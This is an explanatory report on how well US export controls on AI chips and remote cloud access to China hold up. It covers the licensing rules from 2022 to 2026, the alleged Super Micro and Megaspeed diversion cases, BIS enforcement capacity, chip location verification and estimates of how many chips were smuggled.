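# How Leaky Are Export Controls on AI Chips and Cloud Access?

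## What the controls restrict and what counts as a leak

Export controls require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods to certain countries or buyers. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the most powerful AI chips bound for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules, handles licence applications and pursues violations. Chinese companies have still kept training and running large AI models, often on American-designed chips, and observers disagree about how much that counts against the controls. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because people use "leak" for at least five different things, including both crimes and sales that the US government approved.

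### What an AI chip does and why quantity matters

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplication and addition on enormous tables of numbers. Analysts use Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, as a standard for comparison. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design most of the accelerators on the open market, and Google and Amazon design others for their own data centres. None of these companies owns the factories, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all of their accelerators. The chips use stacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes mainly from South Korea. Huawei is the best-known Chinese designer.

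American export controls can apply to chips made in a Taiwanese factory. BIS uses a foreign direct product rule, which extends the licence requirement to goods that foreign plants make with certain American technology, software or equipment. In *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, a public briefing on the first chip controls, Kendler (2022) confirmed that they would cover foreign-made chips in this way.

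Developers need accelerators both to train models and to run them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes how training works. A new model is a series of mathematical operations whose output is meaningless at first. Developers feed it large amounts of data, score its output, and adjust its weights (the numbers that set how much each operation counts) until the output improves. Training the most advanced models takes large clusters of accelerators, and the leading developers have increased the computing power used to train their biggest models by many orders of magnitude in a decade.

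An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take one H100 about 8,000 years, or 32,000 H100s about three months. A company with a tenth as many chips would have to train a smaller model or wait two and a half years.

A trained model uses computing power (compute) every time it answers, so demand grows with the number of users and the length of their tasks. Small groups of chips in scattered buildings can each serve their own users, but they are of little use for a big training run, which needs thousands of chips to communicate constantly. So a given number of chips matters more when one company holds them in one place.

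### How the rules measure a chip

BIS does not list forbidden chips by name. It sets performance thresholds, and the ones that still define a controlled chip date from October 2023. In that rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) defined a measure called total processing performance (TPP). The formal definition takes the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can do per second, in trillions, doubles it, and multiplies by the bit length of the numbers. The doubling is there because manufacturers' datasheets count a multiplication and the addition after it as two operations. In practice one can start from the datasheet:

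TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

For the H100 at 16 bits, the TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. At 8 bits the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, so the TPP stays the same. If a chip's TPP varies with bit length, the highest value counts. The calculation leaves out the extra speed that manufacturers advertise for "sparse" data, where the chip skips zeros, so using the largest number on a datasheet will often give twice the correct TPP.

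In the same rule, BIS added performance density (TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced silicon in square millimetres) to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. If the H100 were split into nine equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 1,760, far below the main threshold of 4,800. But each would keep the H100's density of about 19, so it would still need a licence.

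| Tier in the October 2023 rule | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

BIS reviewed applications to export upper-tier data-centre chips to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it would refuse unless the applicant gave it a strong reason not to. Under an exception for the lower tier, exporters could notify BIS and ship if the government raised no objection within 25 days. The thresholds do not apply to chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres and have a TPP below 4,800, so most gaming cards are exempt.

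TPP determines whether a chip needs a licence. To add up a mixed stock of chips, analysts more often use the H100-equivalent (H100e), the number of H100s with the same 8-bit speed. Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, performs about 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second against the H100's 1,979 trillion, so it counts as 0.15 H100e. This understates how useful H20s are for running models. When a model is answering questions, the bottleneck is often the speed at which data moves from memory to processor, which is 4.0 terabytes a second for the H20 and 3.35 for the H100.

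### The rules since 2022

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* created the category of controlled AI chips and set the presumption of denial for China. BIS gave military and human-rights reasons: faster military decisions, the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and mass surveillance. Kendler described a broader aim, for the United States to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced chips. The original rule covered a chip only if it could perform at least 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits (a TPP of 4,800) and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which matched the arithmetic speed of its best AI chips but needed no licence because their links to other chips were slower.

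In October 2023, BIS closed that route. It said it had learned that chips outside the first rule could train AI models nearly as well as those inside it, so it replaced the test of link speed with the thresholds in the table. It also extended the licence requirement to cover several dozen countries where it feared diversion, which means sending a lawfully bought chip on to a buyer or country that may not have it. Citing reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, BIS added a headquarters test, under which a company needs a licence anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the BIS list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. These changes took effect on 17 November 2023. Some exporters later doubted whether the headquarters test still applied, and BIS issued guidance on 31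 May 2026 that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with easier terms for trusted destinations and companies. It would also have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, those whose developers do not release the weights. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Commerce Department under President Trump announced by press release on 13 May that it planned to rescind and replace the rule.

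Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below the 2023 thresholds. The chip performs 148 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just short of 2,400. On 9 April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China anyway, along with any other chip that matched its memory or link speed. The requirement was addressed only to Nvidia, and the government published no new threshold.

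The next change, in January 2026, loosened the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, subject to conditions, for exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but faster memory.

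The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, covers the use of chips in a distant data centre over a network. It requires a licence for chips that go to data centres which rent large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China. It also adds licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion and formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, which BIS says it never enforced.

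The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), describes this history as a steady expansion of the controls, "albeit in fits and starts". That description fits the range of transactions that need a licence, but it fits the January 2026 rule poorly, because in that rule the government said it was willing to approve sales of a chip at more than three times its main threshold. Any assessment of how well the controls held therefore needs to specify which month's controls it covers.

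### Five things that people call leaks

The clearest kind of leak is a *breach of the law*. For example, a trader in Southeast Asia buys H100 servers, names a local company as the user, and sends them on to China without a licence. Under the headquarters test, a seller also breaks the law by supplying the servers without a licence to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, even if the subsidiary runs them there. That sale would have been lawful in the summer of 2023.

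Renting chips was for years *a use the law did not cover*. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS had stated in advisory opinions in January 2009 and in 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network was outside the export regulations. A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could therefore rent one in a foreign data centre. BIS knew this, and its October 2023 rule cited reports of Chinese companies using data centres abroad and asked cloud providers to comment on possible further rules, which arrived three years later. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes their purpose as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment. Some past rentals may still be disputed, because the new rule contains what Morrison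 Foerster calls "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects that served Chinese customers. The A800 and H800 were a similar gap in hardware, since buying them was lawful and BIS later decided it should have stopped those purchases.

*A sale the government licensed*, such as an H200 shipped under the January 2026 rule, does not evade the controls. BIS justified the rule by citing the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. Many in Congress think that is a poor reason. If they are right, the policy is mistaken, and tougher enforcement would not correct it.

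*Replacement by Chinese chips* involves no restricted accelerators. If Huawei designs a chip and a Chinese factory makes it, China has more compute, but the controls on American accelerators are no leakier than before. The United States tries to slow this production through separate controls on chipmaking equipment, which began in the same October 2022 rule and can also be breached. Some of the production would have happened without any controls, since Beijing wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022.

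Chinese companies can also gain capability developed on someone else's chips through *the spread of models*. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, which is one whose developer has published its trained parameters. A developer can also use distillation, training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. The chip rules do not forbid either practice. The Diffusion Rule would have covered only the weights of closed models, and the November 2026 rule removed even that category from the regulations.

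Licensed sales and smuggling should be counted separately, even though their effects can be similar. If 100,000 H200s reach Chinese data centres, Chinese developers can train much the same models whether the chips were licensed or smuggled. But a licensed sale makes a control *partial*, because the government has chosen to withhold less, while a smuggled chip makes it *leaky*, because the government tried to withhold the chip and failed. Only the smuggled chips are evidence about whether BIS can enforce a restriction it wants to enforce. The remedies differ too. More inspectors will catch smugglers but won't affect licensed sales. A change of licensing policy can end licensed sales in a day, but it may well increase smuggling, because buyers who could have bought chips legally will look for them elsewhere. Adding the two together to conclude that "export controls don't work" mixes a policy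 choice with an enforcement failure, and the total can be used to support almost any policy.

A chip can also move from one category to another. For example, a licensed sale of an H200 becomes a breach if the lawful buyer passes the chip to a military laboratory that isn't allowed to have it. The chip's compute should still be counted only once.

### The leakage share

A raw count of smuggled chips means little without something to compare it with. The natural comparison is the shortage that the controls would have caused if nobody had got around them. This gives the leakage share:

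Leakage share = L ÷ (C − P − D)

Here L is leaked compute, and C is the compute China would have had without the controls. P is the compute China obtained with permission, including licensed chips and chips too weak to need a licence, and D is the compute from chips it made itself. A share of zero means the restrictions held completely, and a share of one means leaks filled the whole gap.

Court cases alone are not enough to estimate L, because most smugglers presumably never appear in one. An analyst also needs the detection rate, which is the share of smuggled chips that ever shows up in an indictment or a news investigation, and the mix of models, since a crate of H20s and a crate of H200s provide very different amounts of compute. P should count deliveries, because a licence only permits a shipment and the buyer may never order. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in 2023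 that the law obliges it to withhold much licensing information unless disclosure is in the national interest, so outsiders work largely from company accounts. D should count finished, working chips with memory attached, which can be far fewer than the chips a factory starts.

C is the hardest to estimate because nobody can observe it. It depends on how much Chinese companies would have spent, how many more chips TSMC could have made (or which other customers would have received fewer), and whether Beijing would have pushed its companies towards domestic chips even without the controls. It is also in the denominator, where errors distort the leakage share most. If C is 100, P is 20, D is 30 and L is 10 (invented figures, in thousands of H100e), the gap is 50 and the leakage share is 20 percent. With L unchanged, the share would be 33 percent if the true counterfactual were 80, and 14 percent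 if it were 120. If permitted purchases and Chinese production nearly filled the gap, the denominator would approach zero and the ratio would become meaningless.

Rented compute can be counted in either P or L. A strict legal reading puts it in P, because renting was lawful before November 2026, disputed cases aside. A broad reading, based on the purpose of the controls, puts it in L, because these were the same chips that Chinese companies could not buy. Adding 15 units of rented compute to the example gives a share of 10 ÷ 35, or 29 percent, on the strict reading and 25 ÷ 50, or 50 percent, on the broad one. Both readings are defensible, provided that the rented compute is never counted in both P and L. Including rented compute also requires a definition of "China." The headquarters test suggests counting all compute that Chinese-headquartered companies can use, wherever the chips are located.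 All four terms must then use that definition and refer to the same date.

The leakage share can also rise without any additional smuggling. If the government licenses another 20 units in the first set of figures, the gap shrinks to 30 and the share rises from 20 to 33 percent, while China's total compute grows from 60 to 80. The share therefore measures how well the remaining restrictions hold, and only the total shows how much compute China has. Neither figure includes models that spread without chips.

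Aggregate compute is roughly the right measure if the aim is to keep a large lead in AI. But the 2022 rule also aimed to keep chips away from weapons designers, and a laboratory that needs only a few hundred chips could get all of them while the leakage share stayed close to zero.

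## How restricted chips are diverted and why checks miss them

AI chip smugglers usually start with a sale that looks lawful. A buyer outside China orders the chips, names itself as the user and sends them on after delivery. Each company and official along the way sees only one leg of the journey, and the papers for that leg can be in order.

Most public knowledge of how restricted chips are diverted comes from criminal cases, which are at different stages. An indictment means that a grand jury has found enough evidence for a charge, which prosecutors still have to prove. All the convictions described here came from guilty pleas, in which defendants admitted the offence in court and were convicted without a trial.

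### The route from the factory to China

Data-centre chips normally travel inside servers, which often hold eight accelerators each. Nvidia sells chips to server makers, who sell finished machines to cloud companies and resellers. The fullest official account of a diverted server's journey concerns Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three men connected with the company. *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a U.S. Department of Justice press release, summarises the indictment and presents every fact as an allegation.

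In such a sale, Nvidia supplies chips to an American company inside the United States. That transfer needs no export licence, and Nvidia depends largely on the customer to know where the finished servers go.

Super Micro's compliance team had more information, since checking sales against the export rules meant knowing who would use the servers and where. It saw purchase orders from a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, along with records and messages that named Company-1 as the end user. Prosecutors allege that these were false, and that two of Super Micro's own people were behind the orders: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office. According to *Nvidia chip diversion*, an Associated Press report in Gulf News, prosecutors later added that Liaw pressed compliance staff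 who had raised concerns to "speed up their compliance review".

BIS may never have received a licence application for the sale. Under the October 2023 rule, sellers needed no licence to ship to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand unless the headquarters test applied. Prosecutors have not said which country Company-1 was in. If it was in one of these three, the false end user misled the government and also kept the sale out of the licensing system. The November 2026 rule narrows this gap by adding licence requirements for five more countries.

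Customs officers saw even less of the diversion. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. An officer who checked either shipment would have found real goods going to the declared destination. Prosecutors allege that Company-1 then had a logistics firm repack the servers in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Only officials in the country of departure could have stopped that last shipment, and they enforce their own country's laws. Malaysia, for example, did not require a permit to re-export American AI chips until July 2025.

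After delivery, the remaining check was a warehouse inspection. Super Micro audited Company-1's stock in August 2025, and the Commerce Department later sent an inspector. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators prepared for these visits by staging thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of machines that were already in China. Before the government inspection, the broker Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun and another man allegedly moved labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies and repacked them in the manufacturer's boxes, and surveillance cameras filmed them.

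Serial numbers are useful when an honest owner has lost track of a machine, but they are much weaker evidence against an owner who wants to deceive, because a sticker can be moved from one box to another. Taking a bigger sample would not have helped either. If a tenth of the servers in a warehouse are fakes and an inspector examines 30 at random, the chance of picking at least one fake is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96 percent. But the inspector still has to recognise the fake, and in this case that would probably have meant opening a machine or switching it on.

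### How much of the Super Micro case is proved

In its March release, the Justice Department alleges that Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. News reports often describe that whole amount as diverted, but prosecutors put a figure on diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China. That is about a fifth of the purchases. The true share could be far higher, since prosecutors wrote that this much went in those few weeks "alone" and that massive quantities went over the whole scheme. For estimates of leaked compute, $510 million is a lower bound for this one buyer and $2.5 billion is an upper bound.

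Those few weeks ended around 15 May 2025, when the Diffusion Rule would have started requiring a licence for advanced chips going to any country. A rush to ship before that date would make sense, although prosecutors did not offer this explanation in the release. If that is what happened, the monthly rate in that period was unusually high, and extrapolating it over two years would overstate the total.

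The number of machines is less clear than the amount of money. In the same release, an FBI official mentions "hundreds of servers" sent to Chinese customers, while the summary of the indictment refers to thousands of dummies. Both can be true. The conspirators allegedly used some dummies for more than one visit and may have made copies of servers that had not yet left, so the number of dummies is not a reliable count of smuggled servers.

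Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April and is awaiting trial, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Chang is a fugitive. Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiring to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, as Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). According to the indictment, he also made false statements to a Commerce Department officer during an inspection in December 2025. His plea is the strongest evidence so far that the scheme existed, but it does not settle how many servers reached China or whether Liaw knowingly took part.

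On 8 December 2026, prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaced an earlier one and added a Chinese businessman named Shuwei "Sam" Shao. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges in *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) that Shao coordinated shipments to China and used his companies as a front to hide that his orders were for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, and for customers in China. One of his companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report in The Korea Times. Shao is a fugitive too, so he may never stand trial in the United States.

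Super Micro is not a defendant. It blames "three rogue individuals" for evading its compliance process and maintains that it blocked Megaspeed as a customer from February 2025, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Liaw kept dealing with Shao after the block. The most specific account is in Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), a weak source because it was written with AI tools. In that account, Liaw asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company and told him in a text message that Megaspeed was the real buyer. If true, this would show a limit of blacklists, because a company that bars a buyer must still recognise it when it orders under another name.

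### Megaspeed and the difficulty of reading import figures

Megaspeed is harder to classify. It imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that traces illicit networks through public records. Bloomberg and The New York Times have reported that this made it the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. At about $30,000 a chip, $4.6 billion would buy about 150,000 chips, or fewer if the total includes much other equipment.

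Those imports have three possible explanations. Megaspeed might have kept the chips in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese companies, which was generally lawful until November 2026. It might have kept them there while a parent company in China controlled it, in which case the sales broke the headquarters test. Or it might have sent the chips on to China. C4ADS found a web of owners who "may have ties" to China, which is relevant to the headquarters test but doesn't prove that the sales broke it. Import records can't distinguish between the three explanations, so counting the whole $4.6 billion as smuggling would be a mistake.

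Prosecutors have now alleged the third, for at least some of the hardware. Gulf News reported that, in the December indictment, they allege Megaspeed helped divert Nvidia technology to China while presenting itself as a lawful cloud provider. They have not charged Megaspeed itself. In November the company described its business as "legitimate and lawful" and said it had procedures for complying with the export rules. Some of its servers may also be among the Super Micro machines in the same case, so adding the figures of $2.5 billion and $4.6 billion could count some servers twice.

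The response to Megaspeed appears to have been slow. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024. Super Micro blocked it in February 2025, and Nvidia put it on its no-sale list in June 2025. Prosecutors charged someone who allegedly bought on Megaspeed's behalf in December 2026. Investigators often have good reasons to let a suspect keep operating while they gather evidence, but they don't recover the chips that leave in the meantime.

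### Smaller routes and other prosecutions

C4ADS looked for diverted chips in Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. Apart from Megaspeed, it found two much smaller routes.

Some Chinese universities and research institutes bought restricted chips directly. C4ADS counted at least 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, bought between July 2025 and January 2026. The buyers obtained them as part of larger contracts worth millions of dollars, through suppliers that C4ADS describes as uncredentialed. Fifty-six chips would fill seven ordinary servers, far fewer than a large training run needs. But most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry, so even this few chips may matter to the military aims of the controls.

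The other route ran through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. C4ADS identified 50 shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. The average shipment was worth $268,000, roughly the price of one eight-chip server. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that goods worth 38 times the C4ADS total went to China in a few weeks.

C4ADS believes that its findings "almost certainly understate the true volume", and it is surely right. It counted only chips named in documents it could search, so servers that smugglers labeled as something else don't appear. The large gap between its trade data and the sums in court cases also suggests that big operators leave few traces in customs records. The data can't be used to calculate how large the undercount is, because nobody knows what fraction of smugglers describe their goods honestly.

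The Super Micro case is one of several prosecutions. In December 2025, prosecutors in Texas announced what they called the first conviction for smuggling AI technology. Alan Hao Hsu, who ran a shell company near Houston, had pleaded guilty in a scheme that used other shell companies and false shipping papers to export more than $160 million of chips, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025). A month later, a Chinese national living in California pleaded guilty to conspiracy over chips worth "tens of millions of dollars", according to Clough (2026), *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China*. The owner of a technology company in the San Gabriel Valley, near Los Angeles, has so far only been accused. Agents arrested him on 1 October 2026 over servers worth more than $300 million, according to the U.S. Department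 of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors also indicted nine people over an alleged scheme to export AI servers (Prior, 2026, *Super Micro (NASDAQ: SMCI) Stock Price Slides*). The charges matter for enforcement because so many servers pass through Taiwan and local police can arrest people whom American agents cannot reach.

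| Defendant or company | Sum involved | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ting-Wei Sun | Part of the $2.5 billion Super Micro case | Pleaded guilty, October 2026 |
| Yih-Shyan Liaw | Same case | Pleaded not guilty, awaiting trial |
| Ruei-Tsang Chang and Shuwei Shao | Same case | Charged, fugitives |
| Alan Hao Hsu | More than $160 million | Pleaded guilty, announced December 2025 |
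| Chinese national in California | Tens of millions of dollars | Pleaded guilty, January 2026 |
| San Gabriel Valley company owner | More than $300 million | Arrested and indicted, October 2026 |
| Nine people in Taiwan | – | Indicted, August 2026 |
| Megaspeed | $4.6 billion of imports, not all alleged to be diverted | Accused in an indictment, not charged |

Only three rows record guilty pleas, and the largest sums are still mostly allegations.

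### What Nvidia could have known

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, but he promised to "get to the bottom" of it given press reports and government statements. He also argued that Nvidia could not easily control diversion because the leaks probably came from its "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*).

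That phrase describes the first Super Micro indictment almost literally. Super Micro was Nvidia's customer, Company-1 was Super Micro's, and the Chinese buyers were Company-1's. Nvidia had no contract with Company-1 or the Chinese buyers and would have depended on Super Micro, a server maker whose own co-founder was allegedly deceiving it.

That defence is weaker for Megaspeed, where Nvidia had done its own checks. According to a Fortune report that Oreskovic cites, Huang told the senators that Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it would not open some boxes. So by June 2025, a very large buyer of Nvidia's hardware had refused to let Nvidia see inside the boxes. The refusal is a warning sign, though not proof of smuggling, and it makes "we found no evidence" less reassuring. Under the export regulations, a company "knows" about a violation if it is aware of a high probability of one, and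 officials can infer that awareness if the company deliberately avoided the facts.

The senators did not accept Huang's account. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, demanded that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter and asked whether such companies could be trusted "without perpetual oversight", according to the *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of having repeatedly lied about chip sales to China and asked why the government had let him put profit ahead of national security. Her accusation goes well beyond what prosecutors have alleged. The indictment unsealed five days after the hearing does not accuse Nvidia or Huang, and two days before it was unsealed, Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had no evidence that Huang broke the law. Nvidia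 has delayed a quarterly financial report while it examines possible export violations.

Huang did not disclose his relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), who led Megaspeed until 2025, and he testified that it continued after Nvidia had stopped sales to the company. US officials have accused her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Whether or not that is true, Nvidia's compliance staff were judging a customer whose former head was close to their own chief executive. A company would normally want someone independent of him to make such a decision, but it cannot arrange that if it does not know about the conflict.

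Nvidia also has little immediate financial reason to look hard for diversion, because it earns the same money from a server whether the server stays in Malaysia or goes on to Shenzhen. The company has argued that smuggled chips are a poor investment because it gives service and support only to authorised products. Yet if even the lower figure in the Super Micro case is right, some Chinese buyers spent half a billion dollars in a few weeks without that support. The fines, lost sales and tighter rules that a scandal could bring are more likely to change a seller's behaviour, but only if somebody else finds the diversion first.

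### What BIS can check and punish

BIS has few resources for this job. Congress gave it about $191 million for fiscal 2024 and about $235 million for fiscal 2026 to cover rule-writing, licensing and enforcement for every controlled product, from chips to machine tools. Company-1 allegedly spent more than ten times the 2026 amount on servers. In mid-2025, BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Servers in the American cases often went through Southeast Asia, so that officer's region was probably the most important in the world for enforcing AI chip controls.

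Export control officers carry out end-use checks, some before BIS grants a licence, to see whether the buyer is real, and others after delivery, to see whether the goods are where they should be. In the early 2020s, BIS completed roughly 1,000 to 1,500 checks a year worldwide, for all goods. An officer abroad has no police powers and needs the host government's cooperation. In China, the Ministry of Commerce has to agree to each visit, and it has no interest in helping to find smuggled chips.

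More inspectors would help, though perhaps not in proportion to their number. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the conspirators had dummy servers ready for both a company audit and a government inspection. One officer who can arrive unannounced and ask to see a server running is more useful than several who count boxes on an agreed date. Storage in a warehouse is itself suspicious, because these servers cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each and lose value quickly. An honest buyer would rarely leave thousands of them unused for months.

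Sun's alleged lies to the officer during the inspection did become part of the case against him, and he has since pleaded guilty. Such checks seem to work better for building a prosecution than for stopping a shipment, because the chips are gone by the time the check takes place. The alleged scheme began around October 2023, and the first charges came 29 months later.

Conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act carries up to 20 years in prison, and conspiring to smuggle goods or to defraud the United States carries up to five years for each offense. BIS can also impose civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction, but how well a fine deters depends on the chance of paying it. If a dealer makes a 10 percent profit on a $100 million sale, the largest fine would be $200 million, so the expected fine exceeds the $10 million profit once the chance of paying it in full is above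 5 percent. If Chinese buyers pay a premium that raises the profit to 50 percent, the threshold rises to 25 percent.

Those thresholds apply to a company with assets that the United States can seize, but they mean little to a shell company with an empty bank account, or to a businessman in China who never travels to a country that might extradite him. Two of the three people in the December indictment are at large. The best targets for deterrence are therefore established firms in the middle of the chain, such as server makers, distributors and logistics companies, and their managers. So far American prosecutors have charged individuals connected with Super Micro but not the company itself. That is fair if the company was a victim of its own executives, but other server makers may conclude that failing to comply leads only to some bad publicity and a dip in the share price.

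### Checking the location of the chip itself

All these checks rely on people and paperwork. Location verification would instead let the chip give evidence of where it is. In the most discussed version, each chip holds a secret digital key that never leaves the hardware. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it, and the landmark measures how long the reply took. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on the distance:

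maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows at most 100 kilometres of distance. Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a correct reply after 8 milliseconds. The chip must be within 800 kilometres if the signal travelled by fibre, or 1,200 kilometres if it travelled through empty space. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so the chip is not there. The method needs no GPS receiver and does not rely on the owner to report the chip's location truthfully.

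A fast reply proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow one does not prove that it has moved to China, because the network may just be congested. A reply that only places the chip within several hundred kilometres of a landmark cannot distinguish northern Vietnam from southern China without a closer landmark. Anyone who copied a chip's key could also answer for it from somewhere else, so the check depends on how well the hardware protects the key.

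A dummy server has no key, so it could not have responded to a query. That would have exposed the alleged deception in the Super Micro case if anyone had sent one. But a real server in a sealed box does not respond either, and Company-1 was supposedly keeping its machines in storage. A workable rule would need a deadline. For instance, it could require each chip to report within 60 days of delivery, with an inspection or a halt in sales if it does not. BIS would then look for missing reports, which are easier to notice than false labels, but it would still have to distinguish smuggled chips from broken ones and from those on networks kept offline for security.

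In December 2025, Nvidia announced software that customers could install to monitor their chips, including their location. Because installation is voluntary, the software will help honest cloud companies find missing hardware but will not expose front companies, which will not install it.

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make location verification compulsory. The original bill would require it on controlled chips within 180 days of becoming law, and would require exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been moved or tampered with. Published accounts disagree about how far the bill has advanced since then. According to Gulf News, lawmakers from both parties were still pushing for tougher measures in December 2026.

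Even a quick and well-drafted law would mostly affect future sales. Manufacturers could perhaps add a location-checking function to some existing chips with a software update, but the holder of a smuggled chip has good reason not to install it. And a chip in a Malaysian data centre can pass every location test while a company in Beijing uses it over the network.

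## Estimating how many chips were smuggled

Nobody keeps a count of smuggled chips, and the people who know most about them have good reason to stay quiet, so analysts have to estimate the total from what has come to light. The most detailed public attempt is *Diversion and resale*, published in April 2026 by the research group Epoch AI. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, about 3 percent of the world's AI compute at that time. The group thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

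Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. Its diversion estimate starts from indictments and news reports about chips diverted from lawful supply chains outside China, and its resale estimate starts from news reports about sellers inside China. The two should roughly agree, since they estimate the same flow of chips. Neither covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Scaling up the known cases

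The diversion estimate begins with 12 cases from 2024 and 2025, which together involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The smallest involves a college student with six chips. The two largest, Super Micro (about 141,000 H100e) and Megaspeed (about 111,000), make up 89 percent of the total.

Both of those figures are inferred, not counted from chips seen in China. For Megaspeed, Epoch AI subtracted the 86,000 or so chips that Nvidia had catalogued at the company's sites from the at least 136,000 it had imported. The missing 50,000 might have gone to China or might have been somewhere else, so the study uses a range of zero to 50,000. For Super Micro, the range is from half to all of the $2.5 billion of servers, because the indictment says that "most" of them went to China. The study also discounts every case for inaccurate reporting, with a median accuracy of 80 percent. Taking the middle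 of each range leaves about 153,000 H100e, a little over half of the original 282,000.

The next step is to allow for schemes that nobody has found:

Smuggled compute = compute in known cases × share that reached China ÷ detection rate

If half of the 282,000 H100e arrived, the known cases brought in 141,000. A detection rate of 25 percent means that these are a quarter of the total, which is then 564,000. The answer is very sensitive to both inputs:

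| Share of known cases that reached China | Detection rate 10% | 25% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 846,000 | 338,000 | 141,000 | 106,000 |
| 50% | 1,410,000 | 564,000 | 235,000 | 176,000 |
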